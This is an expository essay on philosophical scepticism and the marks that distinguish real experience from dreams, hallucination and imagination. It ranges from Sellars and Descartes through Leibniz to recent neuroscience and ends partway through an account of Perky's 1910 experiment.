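A newborn baby can feel pain, and presumably sense red, but has not yet learned to classify anything. If sensing were a kind of knowing, the baby would know that something was red before having any idea what red is. Sellars gave up the claim that sensing by itself provides knowledge. A person may need the sensation to know that something is red, but having the sensation is not the same as knowing it.

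He thought philosophers had missed this because sensations seem so safe from error. He pointed out that it makes no sense to call a sensation of red either mistaken or accurate. A pain can't be mistaken and neither can a stone, but this doesn't make either of them a reason for believing anything.

On Sellars's own view, someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if such reports are a reliable sign of green things and the speaker knows that they are. To call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where a person can justify what they say. So a report may involve no inference and still depend on other things the speaker knows. This seems to make it impossible for a child to start knowing things by observation, because the child would first need to have observed that earlier reports were right. Sellars replied that the child need not have known at the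 time that those reports were right. Someone who has since learned enough can remember the earlier occasions and cite them as evidence.

Defenders of direct acquaintance agree that the baby doesn't know that anything is red, but they deny that only beliefs can justify beliefs. Suppose an adult who has the concept of pain attends to a pain and thinks "this hurts". On one version of the view, her justification is her direct awareness of the pain, of her thought, and of the fit between them. She had to learn the concept, but what she learned is not her evidence, just as a radiologist needs years of training to see a fracture on an X-ray but her evidence for it is on the film. On another version, held by David Chalmers among others, the experience is part of the concept that the person applies to it, which leaves much less room for the concept not to fit the experience.

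Sellars could ask what the awareness of the fit between thought and pain is. If it is a judgement that the two match, it needs a justification too, and if it is another sensation, the original problem returns. Even so, the acquaintance theorists seem to be right about "this hurts", since it is hard to say what further support the belief could need. Their view is harder to defend for "I experience the whole desk clearly", because Schwitzgebel's subjects seem to have misjudged the fit between thought and experience even while attending to it. Schwitzgebel also remarks that Chalmers restricts the infallible beliefs so tightly that little of use may be left.

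Boghossian gives a further argument that at least some self-knowledge must be direct. On a common view of justification, people who infer one thing from another must be aware of the belief they are inferring from. If so, nobody could learn all their own beliefs by inference. To infer that I believe it will rain, I would first have to know that I have some other belief, and to infer that I have that one, I would need to know of yet another. Sellars could accept this, because he denied only that direct knowledge is independent of other knowledge. Direct knowledge may also be fallible. The man on the lake in Maine knew without inference that there was a loon, but he could have been wrong.

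### The tomato and the red patch

Price thought he could doubt the tomato but not the red patch in his consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks this is backwards, because the tomato stays the same while the experience of it changes with every blink and eye movement. He seems right about details. Most people could describe their desk more accurately than their experience of it, and they can go back and check the desk. But Schwitzgebel considers the simplest judgements of each kind, such as "there is a book in my hands" and "I am having an experience of red", about equally secure, once we set aside the possibility of wholesale deception.

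None of this answers the sceptic. Discovering that we were wrong about the edges of our visual field does not tell us whether there is a desk in it. If beliefs about the world had to rest on accurate knowledge of our own experience, our poor knowledge of that experience would make the sceptical problem worse, because a few certainties about pain and bright colours could not support everything we believe about desks and the weather. Schwitzgebel denies that beliefs about the world rest on such knowledge, and the case of the man in Maine suggests that he is right. But the sceptic can still ask what reason anyone has to think their experiences correspond to reality.

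If the woman knows at dawn that she is cold, even though people sometimes misjudge how they feel, then people can know things about a subject on which they are fallible. So a sceptic who grants that we know our own states cannot deny that we know about desks merely because the senses sometimes deceive us. The sceptic needs a reason that applies to the desk and not to the cold. The usual one is that all our experiences, including the cold and the red patch, could be just as they are even if nearly everything we believe about the world were false.

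## If experience could be the same in a false world, do we know the real one?

In *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes grants that his senses sometimes mislead him about things that are tiny or far away, but he rests this conclusion on an experience he finds hard to doubt, that of sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown with a piece of paper in his hands. Stroud (1984), in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, explains that he chose this example because nobody could be better placed to learn something by looking. If Descartes doesn't know that he is by the fire, then nobody knows anything about the world through the senses. A mistake made in poor conditions, like the one about Hume's oar, would not have this consequence.

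Descartes then remembers that he has often dreamt he was dressed and sitting by the fire when he was undressed and in bed. His present experience seems more distinct than a dream, but he has been fooled in his sleep before, and he concludes that there are "no certain marks" by which to tell waking from sleeping. Still, the possibility that he is dreaming does not make him doubt everything. A painter who invents a siren combines parts of real animals, and even one who invented something wholly new would have to use real colours. Descartes thinks that dreams, too, must be made from something real, such as shape, size and number, and that two and three make five whether he is asleep or not.

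To doubt these things as well, Descartes needs a stronger reason than the possibility that he is dreaming. He first wonders whether God might make him go wrong every time he adds two and three, and then supposes instead that a "malignant demon" has arranged for the sky, the earth and his own body to be illusions. He does not think this likely. He still calls his old opinions "highly probable" and imagines the demon to counteract his habit of believing them. He eventually escapes the doubt by arguing that all certain knowledge depends on knowing the true God. Few philosophers now accept this argument, partly because he seems to use his own reasoning to prove that his reasoning is reliable.

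In the modern version of the demon story, scientists have removed a person's brain and keep it alive in a vat, where a computer feeds it the signals it would have received from a body. This suits the sceptic better than a lifelong dream because, as *External world skepticism* notes, a dreamer would have to eat. Philosophers call all such stories sceptical hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, a sceptical hypothesis about a belief describes a situation in which the person would not know the belief to be true, but which they could not distinguish from one in which they did. The belief could still be true. For example, a demon could give a bodiless mind the experience of having hands in front of it while dangling a pair of unattached hands there. The mind would be right that there were hands in front of it, but only by luck.

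### Two sceptical arguments

The best-known argument from these hypotheses is short.

1. If I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
2. I cannot know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The first premise relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing and sees that a second follows from it is in a position to know the second. Fred Dretske thought this principle fails. A father at the zoo tells his son that the animals in a pen are zebras. He seems to know this, because they look like zebras and the pen is labeled "Zebras". It follows that they are not mules painted to look like zebras. But he does not seem to know that, because he has not checked for paint and a painted mule would look the same.

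The usual answer is that closure does not require the father to have the same evidence for both beliefs. He may have other grounds for ruling out painted mules, for instance that zoos have little to gain from painting them. Robert Nozick gave a more general reason for rejecting closure. He held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. By this test, I can know that I have hands, because I would notice if I had lost them in an accident. But I can't know that I'm not a brain in a vat, because if I were one, I would still think that I wasn't. This requirement also rules out ordinary knowledge. Someone leaves a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun, goes indoors, and half an hour later thinks that it can't still be ice-cold. Surely they know this, yet they would have believed it even if some freak event had kept the lemonade cold. If knowledge doesn't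 have to pass Nozick's test, then the test gives us no reason to reject closure or to agree with the sceptic that nobody can know they are not in a vat.

The other argument concerns evidence.

1. My evidence about the world consists of my experiences.
2. My experiences would be the same if I were a handless brain in a vat.
3. So my evidence does not favour my having hands over my being such a brain.
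4. If my evidence does not favour one hypothesis over its rival, I am not justified in believing it.
5. So I am not justified in believing that I have hands.

Philosophers call this the argument from underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which hypothesis to accept. Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, thinks that it begs the question. Someone who agrees with Williamson that our evidence consists of what we know will count the fact that they have hands as evidence, and will reject the first line. Dodd prefers the closure argument because its key premise is weaker. This seems right, since evidence might slightly favour my having hands and still be too weak to rule out my being a brain in a vat. The fourth line is also questionable, as some arithmetic helps to show.

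### What evidence can settle

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once we have some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the "prior", the probability of H before the evidence, and P(E | H) is how strongly H leads us to expect the evidence. To compare two hypotheses, we use the ratio of their P(E | H) values, called the likelihood ratio. The figures below are invented.

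Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that she is dreaming. She reads a line of print, looks away, and reads it again, and the words seem the same. This happens in 99% of cases when people are awake and 30% when they are dreaming. The probability that she is awake and the words seem the same is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the probability that she is dreaming and they seem the same is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030. The probability that she is dreaming therefore drops from 10% to 0.030 / (0.891 + 0.030), or about 3%. A second, independent test with the same result would lower it to about 1%. If the words had seemed different in the first test, it would have risen to about 89%.

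Now suppose she gives a probability of 1% to being in a perfect simulation, which produces exactly the experiences she would have had in the real world. She should expect stable print in 99% of cases either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the simulation is still 1% after she has looked. The same is true of any other test. If scientists at the best laboratory assured her that her brain was in her skull, a perfect simulation would have produced that assurance as well.

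So evidence can settle a local doubt, such as whether she is dreaming, but not the global doubt about whether she is in a simulation. This doesn't establish the sceptic's conclusion, because the woman started out 99% confident that she was not in a simulation, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves that confidence unchanged. The third line of the underdetermination argument can therefore be true while one hypothesis is far more probable than the other. To defend the fourth line, the sceptic has to argue that she was not justified in starting with only a 1% probability that she was in a simulation.

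### Moore's hands

In 1939 G. E. Moore offered to prove that there are external things. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", held up the other and said "and here is another", and concluded that at least two external things exist. He agreed with the sceptic that if he knew he had hands, he could know that no demon was deceiving him about them. But he started from the claim that he did know he had hands, and concluded that he could know there was no such demon. He thought he had better reason to believe he had hands than to believe any philosopher's premise to the contrary.

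Many people find this unsatisfying, and Crispin Wright has tried to say why. Suppose Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins, and John sees a girl who looks like Jessica. He can't reason that she is Jessica and therefore isn't Jocelyn, because her looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only if he already has some reason to think she isn't Jocelyn. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, describes a view on which Moore's experience is similarly evidence of a hand only against the background assumption that there is a material world which the senses broadly reveal. Wright notes that this view leads to scepticism only if the assumption can be justified only by first learning particular things, such as that here is a hand.

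Wright's own solution is that we are entitled to accept the background assumption without evidence, because otherwise we could not be justified in believing anything. By "accept" he means something weaker than "believe", roughly reasoning and behaving as a believer would. This seems to be a good reason for acting as if the world were real, but it is a much worse reason for believing that it is. A sceptic who already acts that way could agree with most of Wright's solution.

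### Letting experience justify belief

James Pryor denies that Moore needs a background assumption. According to his view, which he calls dogmatism, seeming to see a hand gives a person some justification for believing that there is a hand, and this doesn't depend on having justification for believing anything else. Michael Huemer defends a broader version, usually called phenomenal conservatism, which also covers memory and intuition. Such justification can be defeated, for example by learning that the hand is plastic. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* points out that this matches how people ordinarily give reasons. Someone who says that there is an apple on the table, when asked why they think so, will say "Because I see it". It would be odd for them to add that they have reasons to think their eyes are reliable.

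Roger White's objection in *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) uses the kind of arithmetic above. His example is a hand, but a closed box makes the sums easier. A woman thinks it 70% likely that the box contains a real apple, 29% likely that it is empty, and 1% likely that it contains a wax apple that looks perfect. She opens it and seems to see an apple. This rules out the empty box, so the probability of a real apple rises to 98.6%, but the probability of a wax one also rises, from 1% to 1.4%. Looking has made her slightly *less* confident that the apple isn't wax, so it is hard to see how looking could have justified her in ruling that out. Her confidence that it isn't wax must have come from what she believed before she opened the box.

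Moretti answers that her evidence in the calculation is the fact that it looks to her as if there is an apple. Dogmatists say that her justification comes from the experience itself, which presents an apple and not a fact about her own mind. The experience and the fact that she has it may support different conclusions. If the experience directly makes her more confident that there is an apple, her confidence that it is wax can fall. This position is consistent, and Weatherson (2014) likewise concludes in *Probability and Scepticism* that anyone who claims to know from evidence that they aren't a brain in a vat must give up the standard rule for updating.

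Dogmatism seems to make such knowledge too easy to get. A person sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. It follows that it is not a white table under a red lamp, so they have apparently ruled out that possibility without checking the lighting. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* discusses cases of this sort. Most of us would say that if they know there is no red lamp, they know it from their general knowledge of rooms. A dogmatist can agree about lamps, but nobody has similar general knowledge that would rule out being a brain in a vat.

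### Knowing without being able to show it

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is knowledge by the process that produced it rather than by the reasons the believer can give. *Scepticism* (Klein, 1998) describes how this view handles the possibility that I am a brain in a vat. I don't know that I have hands if I am one, but I do if I'm not and the world is generally as I take it to be. So the sceptic can't show that nobody has knowledge merely by describing a situation in which people would lack it.

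Ernest Sosa reaches a similar result by requiring only that knowledge be safe, as in the argument about the cold morning. If the world is roughly as we think, nobody is close to being able to simulate a convincing life for a brain in a vat. My belief that I'm not in a vat could not easily have been false, so it is safe, even though I would still hold it if it were false. But the safety requirement may be too strong. In Juan Comesaña's counterexample, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests down the left road to a Halloween party. The host has told her that if Michael turns up, she should send him the same way and then phone, so that the party can move to another house. A guest who almost disguised himself as Michael asks her the way. He seems to know where the party is after she tells him, although he could easily have worn the disguise, formed the same belief and been wrong.

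Safety also helps less with dreams than with vats, because people dream every night. Descartes had dreamt of sitting by that same fire. Unless waking beliefs have a different basis from dreaming ones, a belief that one is awake could more easily have been false than a belief that one isn't in a vat.

The main objection, however, is that reliabilism makes knowledge depend on whether our senses are reliable, not on whether we have good reason to think they are. Klein reports that other philosophers think we ought to withhold full assent when our reasons are inadequate, whatever caused our beliefs. Suppose someone finds an old thermometer in a shed and reads the temperature from it without any idea whether it works. Even if it works perfectly, they ought not to be sure of the temperature. Reliabilists can reply that people have used their eyes successfully all their lives, but people learned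 that by using their eyes. So reliabilism seems to defeat the claim that nobody knows anything about the world, but it does not give people a way to find out whether they know.

### The better explanation

Russell thought the common-sense view is a simpler explanation of our experience than a lifelong dream. Carter, in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, quotes Russell's example of a cat seen first in one corner of a room and then in another. If the cat is real, it walked across while nobody was looking, and it got hungry between meals as we do. If it is only a series of sense data, it did not exist while out of sight, so it is hard to explain why it was hungrier when it reappeared.

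A well-designed simulation doesn't have this problem, because the computer can keep track of the cat. Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, accepts that a simulation can copy the structure of any ordinary explanation. The computer has a file in place of the hyacinth beside the door, and some other physical property of the file, which Vogel calls a "pseudo location", plays the role of the hyacinth's location. He argues that the copy is still a worse explanation. Two hyacinths can't be in the same place at the same time, and this follows from what it is to be a solid thing in space. Nothing comparable stops two files from having the same pseudo location, so the simulation needs an extra rule to prevent it.

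Matthew Gifford replies in *Skepticism and elegance* (2013) that an object's having a property does not by itself explain why it appears to have that property. Even if the hyacinth is beside the door, we need further laws about light, eyes and brains to explain why it *looks* as if it is there. Once we count these laws, it is no longer clear which explanation has fewer rules.

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues instead from probability. The bare hypothesis that scientists are stimulating my brain doesn't predict experiences like mine. To illustrate this, he had a program make 200 pictures by filling a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, and all of them looked like static. A brain that received random experiences would almost certainly get something equally meaningless. The scientists might have a purpose, but it could be to produce pleasure,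 the sensation of purple, or something funny, and their equipment might lag or their software might have bugs. Only a small range of possible scientists would produce experiences of an ordinary life without a single glitch.

The sceptic can add that the scientists give the brain a coherent life. This raises the likelihood ratio to 1, as in the perfect simulation, but lowers the prior in proportion. If there is a 1% chance that I'm in a vat, and one vat in a thousand provides a coherent life, there is a 0.001% chance that I'm in a vat with a coherent life. The real-world hypothesis also needs an added assumption, that the world is orderly, since it might have been chaotic. But the vat hypothesis needs the same assumption, because a brain, a vat and a computer are lasting objects that obey laws.

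This is the most promising reply to the claim that the two hypotheses are on a par, but it requires us to judge, without evidence, how likely various sorts of scientist are. Huemer relies on the principle of indifference, which treats natural alternatives as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a 100-mile journey took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the probability that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, the probability is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3, because the speed explains the duration. He also says that either natural way of dividing up the vat possibilities favours the real world, and that a sceptic who disagrees should propose another way. One candidate is Nick Bostrom's suggestion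 that advanced civilisations might run vast numbers of simulated worlds. If many of them contain ordinary lives, a tiny prior for living in one is hard to defend. But a sceptic can't easily use this suggestion, since it depends on what we think we know about computers.

Sosa raises a different problem for all these explanations. Few people have ever inferred the world from their experience, and a person who could have made the inference but didn't is like someone who guesses a theorem they could have proved. He also doubts that we could make the inference. It would have to start from facts about experience that we can know without assuming anything about the world, and there may be too few of these without testimony and most of memory. Russell can't use the cat's hunger without remembering that it ate earlier, and Schwitzgebel's subjects had trouble describing even a desk in front of them.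 Carter agrees with Sosa. Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, thinks that the sceptic misleads us by offering a rival explanation at all, because doing so wrongly suggests that we believed in hands because they explained something.

### Brains that cannot say what they are

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that if we had always been brains in vats, we would be saying something false if we said so. A word refers to something partly because of causal connections between the speaker and the thing. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has never had the right causal contact with vats, so its word "vat" refers, if it refers to anything, to whatever in the computer makes it seem to perceive vats. The brain is not inside that part of the computer, so its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. The sentence is also false when a person with a body says it, so anyone who says it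 is wrong.

This may not be much comfort, since a lost hiker can be sure that "I am here" is true and still have no idea where they are. The argument also works only if the brain has always been in the vat. If aliens took it out of its skull last night, its words still mean what they meant yesterday, and "I am a brain in a vat" is now true. Briesen (2008) accepts this limit and proposes combining Putnam's argument with an inference to the best explanation, which he thinks works better against a recent kidnapping. That is plausible, since someone who had lived among real things until yesterday would have ordinary evidence about how often such kidnappings happen, though they would have to trust their memory of it.

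In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, David Chalmers allows that we might have always lived in a simulation like the one in the film, but he denies that we would then be deceived about most things. On his view, we would still have hands and sit at tables. We would be wrong only about what tables are ultimately made of, which is computation, much as people once didn't know that tables are made of atoms. If he is right, knowing that I have hands doesn't require knowing that I'm not in a simulation, because I could have hands in a simulation too.

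The obvious objection is that a computer file doesn't have the shape or position of a hand. Chalmers can say that "shape" and "position", like "vat" for Putnam, refer to whatever produces our experiences of them. This is harder to believe of shape than of vats, because we seem to know what roundness is, and not only that something makes things look round. Vogel's argument depended on a similar assumption about location, since it treated a location as more than a pseudo location. Chalmers's view also doesn't help with a dream, or with a brain that was put into its vat last night.

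Even if he is right about lifelong simulations, the people in them can still make ordinary mistakes. Someone in a simulation could feel their phone buzz when it hadn't, and would find out by looking at the screen.

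## Does any feature of an experience mark it as real?

Someone who checks the screen assumes they are seeing a screen and not dreaming or imagining one. According to the fourth step of the sceptical argument, no feature of a state marks it as veridical, so they could not tell this from the experience itself. Descartes agreed in the First Meditation, but by the Sixth he had found a mark he was willing to rely on. Other philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries proposed more.

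A proposed mark fails if some unreal experiences have it or some real ones lack it. If there were a mark that never failed, the fourth step would be false. A mark that sometimes fails can still be useful, just as a smoke alarm is useful even if toast occasionally sets it off.

### Independence of the will

In the fourth book of his *Essay*, Locke observed that he could call up the smell of a rose from memory and dismiss it at will, but couldn't help seeing light if he turned his eyes towards the sun at noon. He took this as evidence that something outside him caused the light. Berkeley similarly observed in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) that he could not choose what he saw when he opened his eyes in daylight. But he denied that matter exists, and concluded that another mind, God's, produced what he saw.

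They could draw such different conclusions because the observation shows only that the person's will is not the cause. Descartes had already pointed out in the Third Meditation that an unknown faculty of his mind might produce these experiences without his consent, as seems to happen in dreams. Intrusive images are a waking example. For weeks after a car crash, a driver may keep seeing the oncoming headlights against their will.

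It is less obvious that real experiences can lack this mark. A person who waves a hand in front of their face sees a movement they chose to make. Berkeley could reply that they chose to move the hand but not what they would see when it moved. This is a better version of the criterion, but most dreams satisfy it too, since dreamers rarely choose what they will find behind a door. (Some people learn to recognise their dreams and can then partly steer them.)

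### Force and vivacity

Hume begins *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) by dividing everything in the mind into impressions, which include sensations and emotions, and ideas, which are the fainter copies we use in thinking. The two differ in "force and liveliness", but he admits that in sleep, fever and madness our ideas may come close to our impressions, and that some impressions are so faint that we can't tell them from ideas. A nightmare may be far more vivid than an afternoon in the office, and a faint smell of gas in the kitchen may be real. Vividness influences people's judgements in laboratory experiments, but that doesn't show that it is a reliable mark of reality.

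Later in the *Treatise*, Hume argues that vividness and independence of the will, even together, do not explain why we believe in external objects. A toothache is more forceful than the colour of the wallpaper and just as involuntary, yet nobody thinks the ache exists outside them, as most people think the wallpaper does. Hume thought that two other features produce the belief. One is constancy, as when the mountains look the same after he closes his eyes and opens them again. The other is coherence, which means that things change in familiar ways. When he returns to his room after an hour, the fire has burned down, as he has often seen fires do. Hume was explaining why people believe in a lasting world, and he did not think that constancy and coherence proved the belief true.

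### Connection with the rest of life

In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes also distinguishes waking from dreaming by how experiences fit together. He says that memory never connects our dreams with each other and with the rest of our lives as it does our waking experiences. If a man suddenly appeared and then vanished, and Descartes could not see where the man came from or where he went, Descartes would reasonably take him for a phantom. When he can connect an experience with the rest of his life without a break, he is certain that he is awake. This certainty relies on his argument that God is not a deceiver.

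Thomas Hobbes asked in his objections to the *Meditations* whether a person could dream that their dream fitted with their past. Descartes replied that a dreamer cannot really connect the dream with the past but may dream that they do, and will recognise the mistake on waking. This is probably true, but it doesn't help the person during the dream. The mark of being awake is a real connection with the past, and the person can rely only on their impression of a connection, which they can have even when there is none.

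Kant wrote in the *Prolegomena* (1783) that truth differs from dreaming in whether our experiences are connected by the rules that hold for objects, such as the rule that every event has a cause, so that they can stand together in a single experience of the world. The quality of what we experience may be the same in both. An example from the *Critique of Pure Reason* shows what he means by a rule. Someone looking over a house can start at the roof or at the ground, but someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it higher up the river first. We treat the order in which we see the ship's positions as belonging to the ship and not just to our own looking. If someone dreams of a burglary and wakes to find the window unbroken and the television still there, these rules do not connect the dream to what the person sees on waking.

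Some real experiences fit badly with the rest of a person's life. A man who wakes in a hospital ward after an accident may have no memory connecting the ward with the road he was driving along, so by Descartes's test he should suspect that the ward isn't real. Some delusions also fit together very well, because a person who is free to revise a story after each new event can always keep it coherent. A man convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may conclude that a van outside his house is there to watch him, and when it drives away, that they realised he had noticed.

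### Leibniz's method

Leibniz wrote a short paper on this question, *On the Method of Distinguishing Real from Imaginary Phenomena*. Its date is uncertain. *Phenomenalism and Corporeal Substance in Leibniz* (Adams, 1983) gives 1684, while *Harmony as a Criterion of Contingent Truth in Leibniz* (Beizaei, 2025) reports a tentative dating to the 1690s. Leibniz uses "phenomenon" to mean something as it appears to a person, so a real table and a dreamt table both count.

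He begins with three marks that a phenomenon can have on its own. It is vivid if its light, colour or heat is intense enough. It is complex if it has many different qualities and allows experiments and new observations. An apple is complex in this sense, because a person can smell it, bite it, or cut it open and examine the parts. A phantom buzz is much less complex, since it is one brief sensation in one place and ends before anyone can investigate. A phenomenon is coherent if its parts explain one another, or if some fairly simple hypothesis explains them all.

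Other marks depend on how the phenomenon relates to everything else. It should behave as similar things have usually behaved, and what came before should explain it. Leibniz gives more weight to its agreement with "the whole series of life", especially if other people say that it agrees with their experience too. The most powerful mark, which he thinks is enough by itself, is success in predicting future phenomena from past and present ones. He says we should conclude that a phenomenon is merely apparent if it conflicts with those we have already judged to be real.

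Prediction is a better test than coherence because the person has to commit in advance. A man who suspects his neighbours can explain a van whether it stays or goes, but he can't predict both. He may still choose a prediction that is bound to succeed, such as that the neighbours will deny everything. Innocent neighbours would deny it too, so their denial is almost no evidence either way (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1). He may also explain away a risky prediction that fails.

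Some unreal things are also easy to predict. Many people with migraine see a shimmering zigzag that spreads slowly across their view, and after a few attacks they know how it will grow, even though there is no zigzag in the room. Adams discusses how Leibniz could treat a similar case, in which someone seems to see a pink rat. Leibniz apparently held that every perception expresses some event in the perceiver's body. The bodily event is real, and the rat is imaginary if it would have no place in a perfected physics. The person with migraine can likewise predict something real, the activity in their own brain. To test whether the zigzag is in the room, they need a prediction that would come true only if it were there. For example, they could predict that it will disappear when they shut their eyes, but they still see it with their eyes shut.

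Predictability also fails as a test of reality because real events can be unpredictable. For example, nobody can say where the next flash of lightning will be. Leibniz could answer that we can predict what follows the flash, such as thunder, and that the flash fits what we know about storms.

Leibniz thought that his marks, even all together, give only the greatest probability that something is real, not proof. He called this "moral certainty", which is enough to act on. We have "metaphysical certainty" only when denying something would involve a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that our experiences are orderly dreams. He had made this point to the sceptic Simon Foucher in a letter of 1675, which Beizaei discusses. If an invisible power gave us dreams that fitted with each other and with our earlier lives, he argued, we could not tell them from reality until we woke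 up. He asked what prevents a whole life from being "one long well-ordered dream". But he thought that we become more confident as we find more order, and mentioned that microscopes had revealed order in things too small for the naked eye.

Descartes would have said that God would be a deceiver if life were such a dream. Leibniz rejects this. He suggests that our nature may not be capable of real phenomena, in which case we should thank God for giving us phenomena that at least agree with each other and are just as useful. Even if all of life were a dream, he would call it "real enough" as long as it never deceived us when we reasoned well.

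Scholars disagree about what Leibniz meant by "real enough". Adams thinks that Leibniz used "real" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a body is real if it belongs to one orderly system of appearances that all perceivers share. In the stronger sense, something further must underlie the appearances. Beizaei thinks that order is only evidence of reality, not part of what reality is. The dispute matters because, if being real simply *were* being orderly, a perfectly orderly dream would be real and the marks could not mislead us about it. Chalmers similarly thinks that people in a lifelong simulation really have hands. But Adams and Beizaei both think that, in this paper, Leibniz presents the marks as ways of telling what is real and allows that something could have all of them and still not be fully real.

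### Feeling real and being judged real

In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, Charles Lullin, an old man with failing sight and a sound mind. Lullin saw men, women, birds, carriages and buildings, which moved, grew, shrank and vanished, and he knew that none of them were there. Doctors now call this condition Charles Bonnet syndrome. It mostly affects people who have lost much of their sight, and their hallucinations can be detailed, colourful and involuntary. Vividness and independence of the will would therefore have done little to distinguish Lullin's visions from real sights.

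He could reject them because they failed other tests. A carriage does not fit in a living room, and nobody else could see it. The figures in Charles Bonnet syndrome are also usually silent, so they lack some of the variety that Leibniz asked for. People with the syndrome can be fooled, at least briefly, when a hallucination fits its surroundings, such as a cat on the sofa in a home that has a cat. They may then have to try touching it or ask someone else if it is there.

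Derealisation is nearly the reverse. People who have it say their real surroundings seem dreamlike, flat or lifeless, as though they were looking through glass or standing on a film set. It can happen briefly to anyone who is exhausted or panicking, and for some people it lasts for years. People with derealisation still know that their surroundings are real, which is part of how psychiatrists distinguish it from psychosis. Apart from how it looks and feels, a street that seems unreal to them still passes Leibniz's tests: cars arrive when their sound suggests they will, and other people walk along the same pavement.

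An experience's feeling real is therefore different from its being judged real. The feeling is part of what the experience is like, while the judgement is a belief about whether the thing is there. A person with derealisation believes that their surroundings are real, but the surroundings don't feel real to them. Lullin is a less clear example of the opposite, because we know that his figures looked detailed, but it is harder to say whether they felt real to him. When someone says that a hallucination "looked completely real", they may mean that it was sharp, that it felt present, or that they believed in it. If some people with Charles Bonnet syndrome mean that a figure felt present, while knowing that it isn't there, they have the feeling without the judgement.

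The Capgras delusion suggests that the feeling alone doesn't determine what people believe. A man with this delusion thinks that an impostor has replaced his wife, although he agrees that the supposed impostor looks just like her. According to one well-known hypothesis, he recognises her face but has lost his usual emotional response to it. But some people with damage to the frontal lobes also lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces, and they do not conclude that their relatives are impostors. Many psychologists therefore think that the delusion requires a second fault, in how the person evaluates the strange experience. If so, the man with Capgras and the person with derealisation may both sense that something familiar is not quite real, but draw different conclusions from it.

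Most of the time, people believe what feels real without testing it. When they do test it, the feeling may not change. For example, the two Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after people measure them and find they are the same length.

### Combining the marks

No single mark is enough, since each of them has exceptions. Several together can do much better, but how much better depends on whether they tend to fail at the same time. Suppose a woman wakes and sees a man beside her bed, and before considering any marks she thinks it equally likely that he is real and that he is not. He is vivid, he has a voice, and she cannot make him go away. Let each of these features be four times as likely if he is real. If the features are independent, we can multiply the ratios: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds are 64 to 1 that he is real, a probability of about 98%. But perhaps a feverish dream that produces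 one of these features always produces the other two. Then the second and third add nothing, the odds are only 4 to 1, and the probability is 80%. (The figures are again invented.)

Looking for a mark that would fail for a different reason is therefore more useful than collecting more of the same kind. If the woman has an eye disease, it could make her hallucinate a man, but it would not make her sister see him too, so her sister's word is strong evidence. It is weaker evidence if the woman might be dreaming, because she could be dreaming of her sister as well, although dreams often go wrong in ways she could notice if she looked. Her sister's word is no evidence against Leibniz's lifelong orderly dream. The sceptic is right that no combination of marks guarantees that an experience corresponds to reality, but the marks still give a person good reason to think that this man is, or is not,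 in the room whenever the alternative is an ordinary hallucination or dream that would probably fail one of them.

To use the marks, though, the woman has to think of checking, remember enough of what came before, and judge correctly whether it all fits. A dream or a delusion can interfere with each of these. Even without either, people often have to act before they have time to examine things so carefully, as Descartes acknowledged at the end of the *Meditations*.

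## How does the brain decide whether something was seen or imagined?

Someone who pictures a friend's face while looking at a coffee cup usually knows at once, without needing Leibniz's marks, which of the two is on the table. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) point out in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that it would be wasteful for the brain to have separate systems for seeing and imagining, even though that would easily explain how people tell the two apart. A person who wonders whether a couch will fit through a door can picture turning it, but this helps only if the imagined couch behaves as a real one would. A separate system for imagining would therefore need its own copy of everything the person has learned about how things look and move. Copying just the picture of the couch would not be enough, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next in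 the game. Using the visual system for both avoids this duplication, but the brain then needs some way to tell whether activity in that system comes from seeing a couch or imagining one.

Brain scans show that seeing and imagining activate many of the same areas. But a scan averages over thousands of neurons, so it could miss two separate groups lying side by side. Varun Wadia and colleagues avoided this problem by recording single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects. Their participants were people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) describes how the patients looked at objects such as a bird or a saxophone and later imagined some of them. About 40% of the neurons that had responded to the objects became active again during imagining, and the researchers could reconstruct what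 a patient was imagining from the activity. Wadia told Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that these neurons reactivated "with roughly equal strength".

Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) reports another study, which found that imagination draws mainly on later stages of processing, where the brain represents whole scenes and events, rather than on the areas that handle raw sensation. The two findings may be compatible, since recognising a saxophone is a fairly late stage of seeing.

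### Perky's experiment

In 1910 the psychologist C. W. Perky asked people to stare at a point on a screen and imagine a tomato, a banana or a leaf there. Without telling them, she projected a patch of the right colour and shape onto the screen from behind, just bright enough to be visible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, nobody noticed the patches except a couple of times when someone mishandled the projector. The participants thought they were imagining everything they saw, although some were surprised that their banana was upright, and one who was trying to imagine a maple leaf saw an elm leaf instead.

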